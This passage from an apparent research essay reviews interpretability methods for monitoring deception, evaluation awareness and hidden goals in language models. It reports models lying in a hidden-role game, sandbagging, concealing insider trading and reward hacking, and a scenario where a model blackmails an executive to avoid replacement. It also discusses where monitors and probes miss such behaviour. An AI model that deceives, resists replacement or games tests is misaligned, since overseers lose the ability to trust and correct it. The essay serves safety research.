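This pattern could be tiling, with the SAE splitting harmful intent, a graded quantity, into several features. The same pattern would also appear if harmful intent were a loose category of separate topics, such as weapons, fraud and malware, each with its own feature. The linear probe's success shows that a single direction was enough to separate these prompts. One could test the tiling explanation by ordering prompts by severity and checking whether each feature fades as the next becomes active.

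Ordinary causes explain at least part of the gap. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of it, so the original SAEs had been trained on too little chat text. Reconstruction error also contributed. Training linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones lowered the score by only about 0.002 on test prompts similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The information that an SAE discards therefore matters most on inputs unlike the training data, which are also the inputs where a monitor most needs that information.

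Smith and colleagues considered four explanations: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly, the dictionary may be missing some directions, or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They guess that several are true. Only the first is close to the hypothesis about continuous parameters, and even that one doesn't require curves. They also say it's unclear whether a model has a canonical set of true concepts.

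One task is a narrow basis for judging SAEs, but a broader comparison gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained SAE probes and ordinary linear probes on many classification datasets, including with scarce data or corrupted labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but worse on average under every condition. Adding them to a pool of other methods did not consistently improve performance either. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes did best on simple datasets for which the dictionary had one highly relevant feature. In one such case, a single feature predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as well as the dataset's own noisy labels did.

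The team's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the team built a stronger baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. They also found that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness, since newer SAE designs reconstruct better without a matching improvement in the probes. If reconstruction error were the main cause of the gap, the newer designs should have narrowed it. Smith and colleagues add that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

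### Lies that left the deception features silent

These comparisons test features as inputs to a classifier. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the simple alarm by checking whether features with deception in their labels fire when a model lies. The study adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide their allegiance. Each model received a made-up transcript of the earlier rounds and the role of secret leader of the minority side. The other players then demanded to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably make it lose, and nobody enforced the game's rule against lying.

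All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only twice and none more than 30 times. The team then examined Gemma 2 with the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

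Continuous variables could explain this. A model that compares the gain from a lie with the chance of exposure might lie without any state that a "deception" feature could match. But the experiment doesn't show such a calculation, and the feature labels suggest a simpler explanation. "Misinformation in news contexts" seems to describe a text's topic, and there's no reason for that feature to fire when a player claims to be on the other team. The prompt also included instructions to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the model may have represented its lie as an ordinary move in a game. The game is about secrecy, so the one active feature might well fire for honest players too.

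DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to prevent the lies by steering. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, turning them down as far as the software allowed and turning some up, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Turning down an inactive feature changes nothing, so if Llama's deception features were as inactive as Gemma's, it is unsurprising that turning them down didn't work. It is more informative that turning features up didn't work either.

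Bhalla and colleagues propose that such failures occur because adjusting one feature pushes the activation off a manifold instead of along it. Some of the steering in the game produced repetitive, incoherent text, which is consistent with the activation having left its normal range. But steering too hard along any direction can do the same, and the result for bananas suggests that single features work well enough for some topics.

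The study's other half is more encouraging. The team gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and compared the average strength of every SAE feature when it made the trade and when it refused. The overall patterns separated the two groups, even with unlabelled features. That would fit the view that SAEs scatter information without losing it. But the labelled features that differed most, in a separate SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, quantity fields in structured data, and code for executing trades. These features may reflect the wording of the prompts or the mechanics of a trade rather than dishonesty.

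### Evaluation awareness and features as leads

SAE features have worked better for finding what to investigate. While preparing their data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the ordinary linear probe, so their comparison slightly understates the value of the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an SAE, by looking at the texts to which a linear probe gave the highest scores.

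The most important success is detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly showed this awareness about 13% of the time in one set of tests. To look for awareness the model didn't voice, Anthropic examined how its internal representations changed over training. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger, and they fired on emails meant to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more.

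Neither label is "I am being tested", and the one about rationalism is just a topic. The imprecise labels did little harm because the researchers treated them as suggestions, then intervened on the features to see what they did. They also didn't need a complete dictionary, since a few relevant features were enough to show that the model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

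Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview again reports on suppressing internal representations of evaluation awareness and measuring unspoken evaluation awareness. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, describes an SAE trained about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, with features such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, a summary of the alignment assessment, says Anthropic also used features for deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness to monitor transcripts from training. This is the closest published use to the alarm in the four premises, though Anthropic was searching training records and didn't have to judge live traffic.

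By September 2026 Anthropic had changed tools. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a Claude-based investigator that reads transcripts with the help of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method for translating activations into English. In one test, the model supported an emotionally dependent user through many simulated months and behaved well. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a grader, but the translations described the conversation as a scored exercise. In another case, the model wrote that a new strategy had won decisively in its runs, but according to the translations the model had never run anything. An investigator that reads free text doesn't have to choose features in advance. However, Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the findings don't show how often the method would miss problems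 in unflagged ones.

Such measurements are becoming more necessary. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Claude Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

When Anthropic suppressed features linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains only part of the model's improvement over them. This assumes that the suppression removed most of the awareness. If suspicion is a matter of degree and the SAE divided its range among many features, researchers who suppressed only the features they recognised would have left the model partly suspicious. It would then behave better than a model with no suspicion, and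 the experiment would understate the effect of being tested. The model did voice less suspicion, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because it can recognise a test without saying so.

One could check this by training a probe for evaluation awareness on the whole activation and testing whether it still detects awareness at later layers after the suppression. If it does, the features covered only part of the state. Otherwise, the conclusion is safer, though a probe can also miss things.

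## Detecting deception and goals that are not single features

A supervised probe avoids the problem of choosing features. It learns from labelled lies and honest statements, and only needs a flat boundary that separates the two. The model needn't contain a feature for lying, and it doesn't matter how an SAE would divide one up.

The labelled examples show where that boundary is only in the situations they come from. Under the invented rule for lying, a probe trained on examples with the same stakes can end up measuring only the chance of being checked, so its threshold is wrong once the stakes change. More varied examples fix this if the full boundary is flat in activation space, but not if it's curved.

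Most studies report AUROC, which can hide a probe's misplaced threshold. Suppose a model lies when the chance of a check is below a threshold that depends on the stakes, and a probe measures only that chance, giving low chances a high score. In any test set with fixed stakes, every lie outranks every honest statement, so the AUROC is 1. If the model's threshold is instead 0.2 in half the test cases and 0.8 in the rest, and the chance of a check is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both halves, the AUROC is still 0.82. Several deception probes score below 0.5, which happens only when a probe relies on something that correlates with lies in its training data and with honesty in the test data.

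### From facts about whales to insider trading

The usual recipe for training a probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how it works. The experimenters write a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, into the model's reply twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which prompt came before the statement. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

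Although these probes were trained only on short facts, they reached AUROCs above 0.96 on quite different behaviour, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and concealing insider trading. This suggests that at least some kinds of deception share a direction. In later tests, however, such probes often flagged fiction and role-play, so the shared direction may cover much more than deception.

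### Kumar's tests on Gemma 3

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one dataset, the model is told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Another consists of role-play, and a third comes from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's answer contradicts what it seems to believe. The factual-question probe scored at least 0.998 on new examples from its own dataset at every model size. Probes scored much worse when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, as the results for the largest model show.

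| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy separate regions, and that the separation increases in larger models. A control for the choice of layer is meant to rule out a simpler explanation, that the best layer differs between datasets. But the control gives an average transfer score of 0.60 for this model before any change of layer, while the six scores in the table average 0.42, so it's unclear what the control measured.

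Kumar also had the models answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The score of the 27-billion-parameter model's probe fell from 0.993 on plain answers to an average of 0.485 across the styles, no better than chance. A new probe trained on data that included four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four, and a probe trained the same way for the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.979. Kumar attributes the earlier failure entirely to narrow training data.

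Varied training explains only a small part of the recovery. For the second experiment, Kumar moved from layer 27 of the largest model to layer 34. A probe trained there without any styles already averaged 0.92 on the unseen styles, so varied training added only about 0.06. On robotic answers, the probe trained without styles scored 0.998, compared with 0.429 at layer 27. The smaller model's ordinary probe also improved between the two experiments, from an average of 0.76 to 0.91 across the eight styles.

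### One direction, but perhaps not for lying

Kumar rejects the idea that deception is a single direction, because a probe limited to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That dimension was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, which could easily reflect topic or wording. Probes with five components scored 0.91 to 0.99. Yet a linear probe on k components u₁ to u_k computes

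Σ β_j (u_j · a) = (Σ β_j u_j) · a

and the right-hand side is the activation's length along one direction. The logistic probes that scored 0.998 are single directions too. Kumar's result shows that the direction separating the two groups isn't the one with the most variance. It is no evidence against a single direction within a dataset.

There was also no sign of a curved boundary. A small neural network, which could have fit one, scored within 0.001 of the linear probe at every size, though a score of 0.998 leaves almost no room for improvement.

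In another test, Kumar found no statistically significant subspace for deception in any dataset. The test compared the variance of the differences between deceptive and honest activations with the variance of copies in which the signs of some differences were flipped at random. Flipping a difference's sign doesn't change its squared length along any direction, so the copies keep all the variance of the real data. The test could therefore hardly have detected a subspace for deception, even an obvious one.

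The most serious problem is that in 29% to 41% of the factual-question examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probe scored at least 0.998 on both these examples and confirmed lies in both models Kumar checked. It seems to detect the instruction to deceive, or the state it produces, rather than the lie.

Kumar acknowledges this and suggests that such a probe could still monitor intent. That would be useful if a model that decides to lie on its own enters a similar state. The insider-trading results give some reason to think it does, but Kumar's data can't show whether it does, because all the deception in the data comes from prompts. Differences between prompts might also explain much of the poor transfer between datasets.

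### Choosing a better direction

Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe's performance depends mostly on the prompts used to train it. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. The prompts' share was almost the same in Llama 3.3 70B.

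Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across ten datasets, the original recipe had an average score of 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Picking the best prompts for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one MASK dataset, in which models contradict facts they know, prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the prompts by their scores on the test data. Still, they conclude that a developer should decide which kind of deception to worry about and train a probe for it.

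Separate probes would also be the natural response if deception were several regions in a space of parameters. But in the same study, linear probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on new examples from it in nine of the ten cases, so flat boundaries work well locally. The information was available to a linear probe, but the standard recipe had found a direction that didn't use it.

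Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that the original training data can contain a better direction for detecting deception than the one an ordinary probe finds. They trained probes on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concealed insider trading and sandbagging. An ordinary probe scored 0.706 on reports about the insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and searched for a small subset that would help a probe transfer better. A probe using about 15 of these directions scored 0.929 on the insider trading reports, and one using about 14 scored 0.832 on sandbagging.

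The search used labelled examples of the lies the probe was meant to detect, which a developer facing a new kind of lie wouldn't have. So Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. A language model read the role-play passages at the two extremes of each direction, described what distinguished them, and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe using the 19 directions that the language model rated highest scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

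In both versions, the final weights came from role-play lies alone. The same narrow data can therefore produce a direction that transfers well, but ordinary training produced one that doesn't. This favours the simpler explanation that probes learn accidental features of their training sets, at least in the one model and one training set tested.

*Rift* (2026) provides further evidence for a shared direction. It reports a linear probe that transfers unusually well, averaging 0.821 when trained on role-play lies and tested on a bluffing game, or the reverse. A probe trained only on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even with prompts of matched length. English wording can't easily explain the result across languages, but the probe could still be detecting the instruction to lie, which has much the same meaning in every language.

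### When knowing the answer makes it a lie

The worst transfer scores come from lies about knowledge. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models told in several settings. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. On Mistral Small 24B's answers in this dataset, five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19, including a quadratic probe, which can draw a curved boundary.

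On average, the quadratic probe was no better than the linear one in Mistral, but somewhat better in Gemma 2 27B. The best type of lie to train on varied. Omissions worked best for detecting denials of knowledge, other types worked best elsewhere, and a mixture of all three was never the best. That counts a little against the idea that varied training data will solve the problem, although the mixture may have contained fewer examples of each type. Probes on SAE features did about as well as probes on raw activations.

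*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports an ordinary reason for the extreme scores on this dataset. Llama 3.3 70B denies having knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that associates such modest replies with honesty will therefore give nearly all the lies lower deception scores than the honest answers.

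To control for the wording of replies, the team built a direction for whether the model knew the answer. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply to every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. On replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", this direction distinguished lies from honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. Differences between the questions may have contributed to this result, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

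These lies show how a boundary can do more than shift. Let k be 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if the model claims to know and −1 if it denies knowing. The reply is false when k and s differ, which is when

k · s = −1

A linear probe that reads only k and s computes w₁k + w₂s + b. Its scores for the two false combinations, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to 2b, and so do its scores for the two true ones. It therefore can't give both false combinations a positive score and both true ones a negative score. A denial of knowledge is a lie if the model has the knowledge, whereas a claim to know is a lie if the model lacks it. A probe that learned only one of these rules would do far worse than chance on the other kind of statement.

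The problem disappears if the model computes the mismatch itself and stores it as a flag. Al Zami and colleagues can't tell whether Llama does this, because their knowledge direction concerns only denials of knowledge. Repeating the experiment with false claims to know could help settle the question. If the direction's relation to lying reversed, the direction would be tracking only one component of the lie. The boundary between lying and honesty would then depend on a second variable, which is the same problem for a linear probe, even if neither variable were continuous.

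### What a moving boundary would predict

A probe may transfer poorly because its training data are narrow or because the boundary it has to learn moves. Training one linear probe on data from every setting can help separate these explanations. If narrow data are the only cause, that probe should work in every setting. If the boundary also bends or turns as a second quantity changes, the probe should still make errors, and they should vary with that quantity in a regular way. A probe that can use the product of the two quantities should then do better.

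Training on pooled data has given mixed results. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on all the other datasets together, and it averaged about 0.92, excluding the hazardous-knowledge lies. They also cite earlier work in which a probe trained on several settings only matched the best probe trained on one. Neither result shows whether the remaining errors depend on a second quantity.

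In the middle layer of the same Llama model, a standard probe generally scored the hazardous-knowledge lies above honest answers, but it caught none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. A shifted border would produce this pattern, but a difference in topic could too, by raising or lowering every score in the dataset. Even with the threshold reset for each dataset to flag 1% of its own honest answers, none of the six detectors the team compared caught half of the lies on any model.

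*Think Before You Lie* (2026) comes closer to treating deception as a region. It reports that deceptive answers flip more easily than honest ones when researchers paraphrase the question, sample a new answer or add noise to the activations. It suggests this is because deception occupies narrower regions of activation space than honesty does. These results don't test whether a region's boundary moves, since a narrow region can have a fixed boundary.

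A direct test would keep the wording and the type of lie constant, vary the stakes and the chance of being checked separately, and record where the model starts to lie and where the probe's score crosses its threshold. None of these studies does this, so they give almost no evidence about whether deception has a moving boundary, though they give strong evidence that probes respond to the wrong cues.

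A probe that detects deception may also miss what controls it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that models tell on instruction with lies they tell unprompted, and reports that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it. An experiment on the stakes would therefore have to change the model's estimates as well as measure them.

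### Goals as items and goals as weights

A goal may be an item that a model represents, such as "please the reward model", the program that scores a model's answers during training. A monitor could look for that item. But a goal can also be a weight in a trade-off. Suppose a model gives each possible answer x the value

U(x) = w_h · h(x) + w_r · r(x)

where h is how much the answer helps the user and r is how much the reward model would like it. The model gives the answer with the highest value. An honest answer has h = 1 and r = 0.5, and a flattering one has h = 0.8 and r = 1. The model flatters when 0.5 w_r is greater than 0.2 w_h, which means that w_r / w_h is above 0.4. Two models with ratios of 0.3 and 0.5 would have the same list of goals, and would behave identically whenever one answer was best on both counts. Only the second would flatter the user here.

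In this case, a monitor might not find the two weights in the activations, because they could be built into the network's fixed parameters. Activations hold what changes from run to run, such as the estimates of h and r for a particular answer, and a probe can't learn to detect something that never varies in its training data. An auditor would have to compare models, or offer one model many choices and work out the ratio of the weights from what it picks.

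The main evidence that models represent goals as discrete items is an experiment at Anthropic. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified the objective, using methods that included searching SAE features, testing the model's behaviour and analysing its training data.

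SAE features helped the teams find a goal that nobody had told them to look for, which is what an audit needs. But the case was favourable because part of the model's training text described the biases in words. The objective was therefore also a topic in that text, and SAE features are good at picking out topics. A trade-off weight that emerged from ordinary training might have no such description.

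### Persona features

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving wrong advice about cars, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which nobody directly trained it to do. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after such training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Out of 2.1 million SAE features, they picked the 1,000 whose average strength had increased most on a set of test questions. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

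The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The change in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The web documents most closely connected with these features contained stories about villains and domination.

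A mixture of features, each active to a different degree, describes these results better than a list of goals that are either present or absent. Ten features out of millions gave researchers control over the behaviour, but none of the ten is a goal. They represent characters and styles of writing, and the models differed in how strongly each one was active. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

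When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably stronger at 5% bad data, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, so an auditor tracking the feature's average strength would have had an early warning.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could measure it automatically, and compared models separated by a short period of training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they would still have needed a test for the behaviour to show which of the 100 mattered.

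### Distance from the ordinary assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) place a model's current character on a single continuous scale. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. To get the assistant axis, they subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant character. They use how far an activation extends along this direction to measure how close the model is to its usual character.

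Models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions about their own nature. The position after one turn predicted harmful replies in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

The team used the scale to intervene as well. If v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest acceptable position, their method replaces an activation a by

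a − v · min(a · v − τ, 0)

The method raises any activation below τ to exactly τ and leaves the rest unchanged. With τ = 5, for example, it adds 2v to an activation at 3. Applying this at several layers cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

A model's distance from its usual assistant character is the clearest case for a scale, and today's tools can already measure it because the scale is a straight line. But the scale is crude. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, yet a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions to capture 70% of the variation between roles. A large distance is a good reason to look more closely at a conversation, but it shows only that the model has left its usual character, and a model with a hidden goal might still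 behave like an impeccable assistant.

### Emotions that change the odds

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a larger set of graded influences in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting vectors vary most along a direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which accounts for 26% of the variance. The next direction accounts for 15% and roughly separates calm emotions from intense ones. Psychologists have long used the same two dimensions to describe human emotions, and the team didn't find the match surprising, since the model learned from human writing.

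The vectors respond to amounts as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported having taken some Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the reported dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the prompts differed by only one digit.

These vectors also affect behaviour. In one scenario, an early version of the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. On coding tasks with impossible tests, changing the steering along the same vector from strongly negative to strongly positive raised reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. Some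 of the steered transcripts showed no desperation, so someone reading only the text might have missed the cause.

Adding a little anger made blackmail more common, but adding more made it less common, because a very angry model told the whole company about the affair and gave up its leverage. Happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail, so how pleasant an emotion is isn't enough to predict its effect. An alarm with only a minimum threshold could work for desperation, but one for anger would also need an upper limit to single out the levels that make blackmail more likely.

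These results support scales of influence on behaviour, but not of commitment to a goal. Desperation makes the model more likely to use drastic means, much as a larger weight in a trade-off would. The closest thing to a measured weight comes from an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". However, these are stated preferences and may not match what the model does when it has a task to finish.

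The team proposes monitoring such vectors in real time and adding safeguards when desperation or anger is extreme. But the vectors represent the emotion relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood. An attempt to find a lasting mood produced a probe that activated on passages with little emotional content. A monitor would have to read the vectors at every token and combine the readings in some way. It would also have to distinguish the assistant's emotions from those of a character it is writing about, since the same vectors represent both.

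Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the emotion vectors may reflect other variables, which represent features of the model's situation, such as how constrained it is, how likely it is that somebody is monitoring it, and whether its actions can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories pick up part of this information. A monitor built on the 171 emotion vectors would miss anything the model represents at right angles to all of them.

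The proposal would explain why no single emotional scale tracks misconduct. In Claude Mythos Preview, desperation rose before reward hacking, but steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative emotions reduced them. If the proposal is right, a real model might also represent the chance of being monitored, which is the central quantity in the invented rule for lying. Peiris does not measure these situational variables, and the Mythos Preview results could instead mean that different emotions lead to different kinds of misbehaviour.

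The two readings make different predictions about concealment. Anthropic's published analysis of episodes where the model hid what it had done used SAE features and English descriptions of activations, but didn't report the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on those episodes. If the probes stayed flat while features for concealment and avoiding suspicion fired strongly, a monitor for desperation would miss this kind of deception. If the probes rose and fell with those features, the case for monitoring emotions would be much stronger.

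## Tools that recover subspaces and manifolds

Probes need labelled examples, but researchers can't use a transcript to label quantities such as a model's estimate of the chance that it is being monitored. They have therefore developed methods that look for continuous variables without labels. Some regroup the features of an existing SAE, and others replace the SAE with a dictionary whose entries have several dimensions.

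### Regrouping SAE features

To reassemble a variable that an SAE has split across several features, a researcher first has to find those features. Bhalla and colleagues look at which features fire on the same tokens. The features' directions are a poor guide, because features that tile a circle can point in opposite directions and those in a compact group may be at right angles to one another.

They write s_i = 1 if feature i fires on a token and s_i = −1 if it doesn't. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets whose atoms influence one another:

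p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i ), with the left-hand sum over all pairs i < j

Here p(s) is the probability of a whole firing pattern s, and h_i accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling J_ij measures how the firing of features i and j is related when all the other features are held fixed. Switching feature j on multiplies the odds that feature i fires by exp(4J_ij). A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by about 7.4, a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about 7.4, and a coupling of zero leaves them unchanged.

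Couplings are more informative than plain correlations because they account for the other features in the model. Features for snow and gloves might fire together only because both go with cold weather. If the Ising model includes a cold-weather feature, the coupling between snow and gloves should be close to zero.

The signs of the couplings also show how the SAE has divided a variable. Capture makes the couplings mostly positive, because the same features fire for every value. Shattering makes them strongly negative, because the feature for March is off when the feature for August is on. Dilution produces a mixture. The method therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

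Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of relatedness on nine features from an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, but so did a simpler measure, the chance that one feature fires given that another does. Similarity of direction and correlation between firing strengths both failed to separate them. The test is too small to show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation.

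They then applied the Ising method to a whole SAE for layer 19 of the same model. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which the team had already found with labelled prompts. It also found a group they hadn't been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific text, specifically measurement error and imprecision. This is encouraging for oversight because the uncertainty is a graded, fairly abstract quantity that nobody had to specify in advance. But firing statistics show only that the features are statistically related. It would take an intervention to show that later layers use this uncertainty, or that it is related to the model's confidence in its own answers.

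The team call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", because many SAE features respond to several things at once, which blurs the statistics. Goodfire, where most of them work, also doubts that regrouping is the most efficient approach. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports little success with Ising-style grouping and similar methods on SAEs for vision models.

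Features for rare states are also harder to regroup. Suppose an SAE has split a rare variable into features that each fire once in 100,000 tokens. Two unrelated features that rare would fire together only 0.05 times, on average, in 500 million tokens. So if two of these features never fire together, we can't tell from the data whether they exclude each other or are unrelated. Overlapping features would be easier to link because they do fire together. If the SAE never learned any features for the state, there is nothing to regroup.

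### Selecting whole blocks

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) change the dictionary so that each entry is a subspace of several dimensions, called a block. They assume that an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds, and their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) gives each manifold a block to lie in.

Each of the G blocks in the dictionary has b directions. For a given activation, the encoder computes b numbers for every block by taking weighted sums. It then works out each block's norm, which is the length of its list of numbers:

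‖z_g‖ = √(z_g1² + … + z_gb²)

It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the other blocks to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds the results, so â = Σ z_g D_g, where D_g holds the directions of block g. If b is 1, this is nearly the same as an SAE that keeps its k strongest features.

For example, if the clock face is centred at zero and one block holds the directions u and v, the block's two numbers for a month are r cos θ and r sin θ. Its norm is r for every month, so the block is as active in January as in July. The two numbers together give the angle θ.

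A BSF's encoder omits the ReLU, which sets negative strengths to zero in an SAE. With a ReLU, the block could represent only a quarter of the plane. Its numbers for June through September would all be (0, 0), and April and May would differ from March only in strength.

The selection rule uses the norm because a block's axes are arbitrary. Rotating u and v by the same angle within their plane, and adjusting the encoder to match, changes the block's individual numbers but not their norm or the points the block describes.

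Fel and colleagues also derive block selection from a simple probabilistic model. Each block is on with probability π. When it is on, its position is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R and volume V, and the activation also contains random noise with variance σ². The most probable set of block positions is then the one that minimises

½ ‖a − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log( V(1 − π)/π )

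Every active block incurs the same penalty regardless of how many of its coordinates it uses. Unlike an ordinary SAE's penalty, this penalty therefore does not favor adding more directions around a circle.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large dictionary, because there are too many combinations of blocks to try. Fel and colleagues therefore built three approximations:

- The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
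- The Grassmannian BSF uses the decoder's directions for encoding too, apart from one learned scaling factor, and requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular and of length one. It also keeps k blocks.
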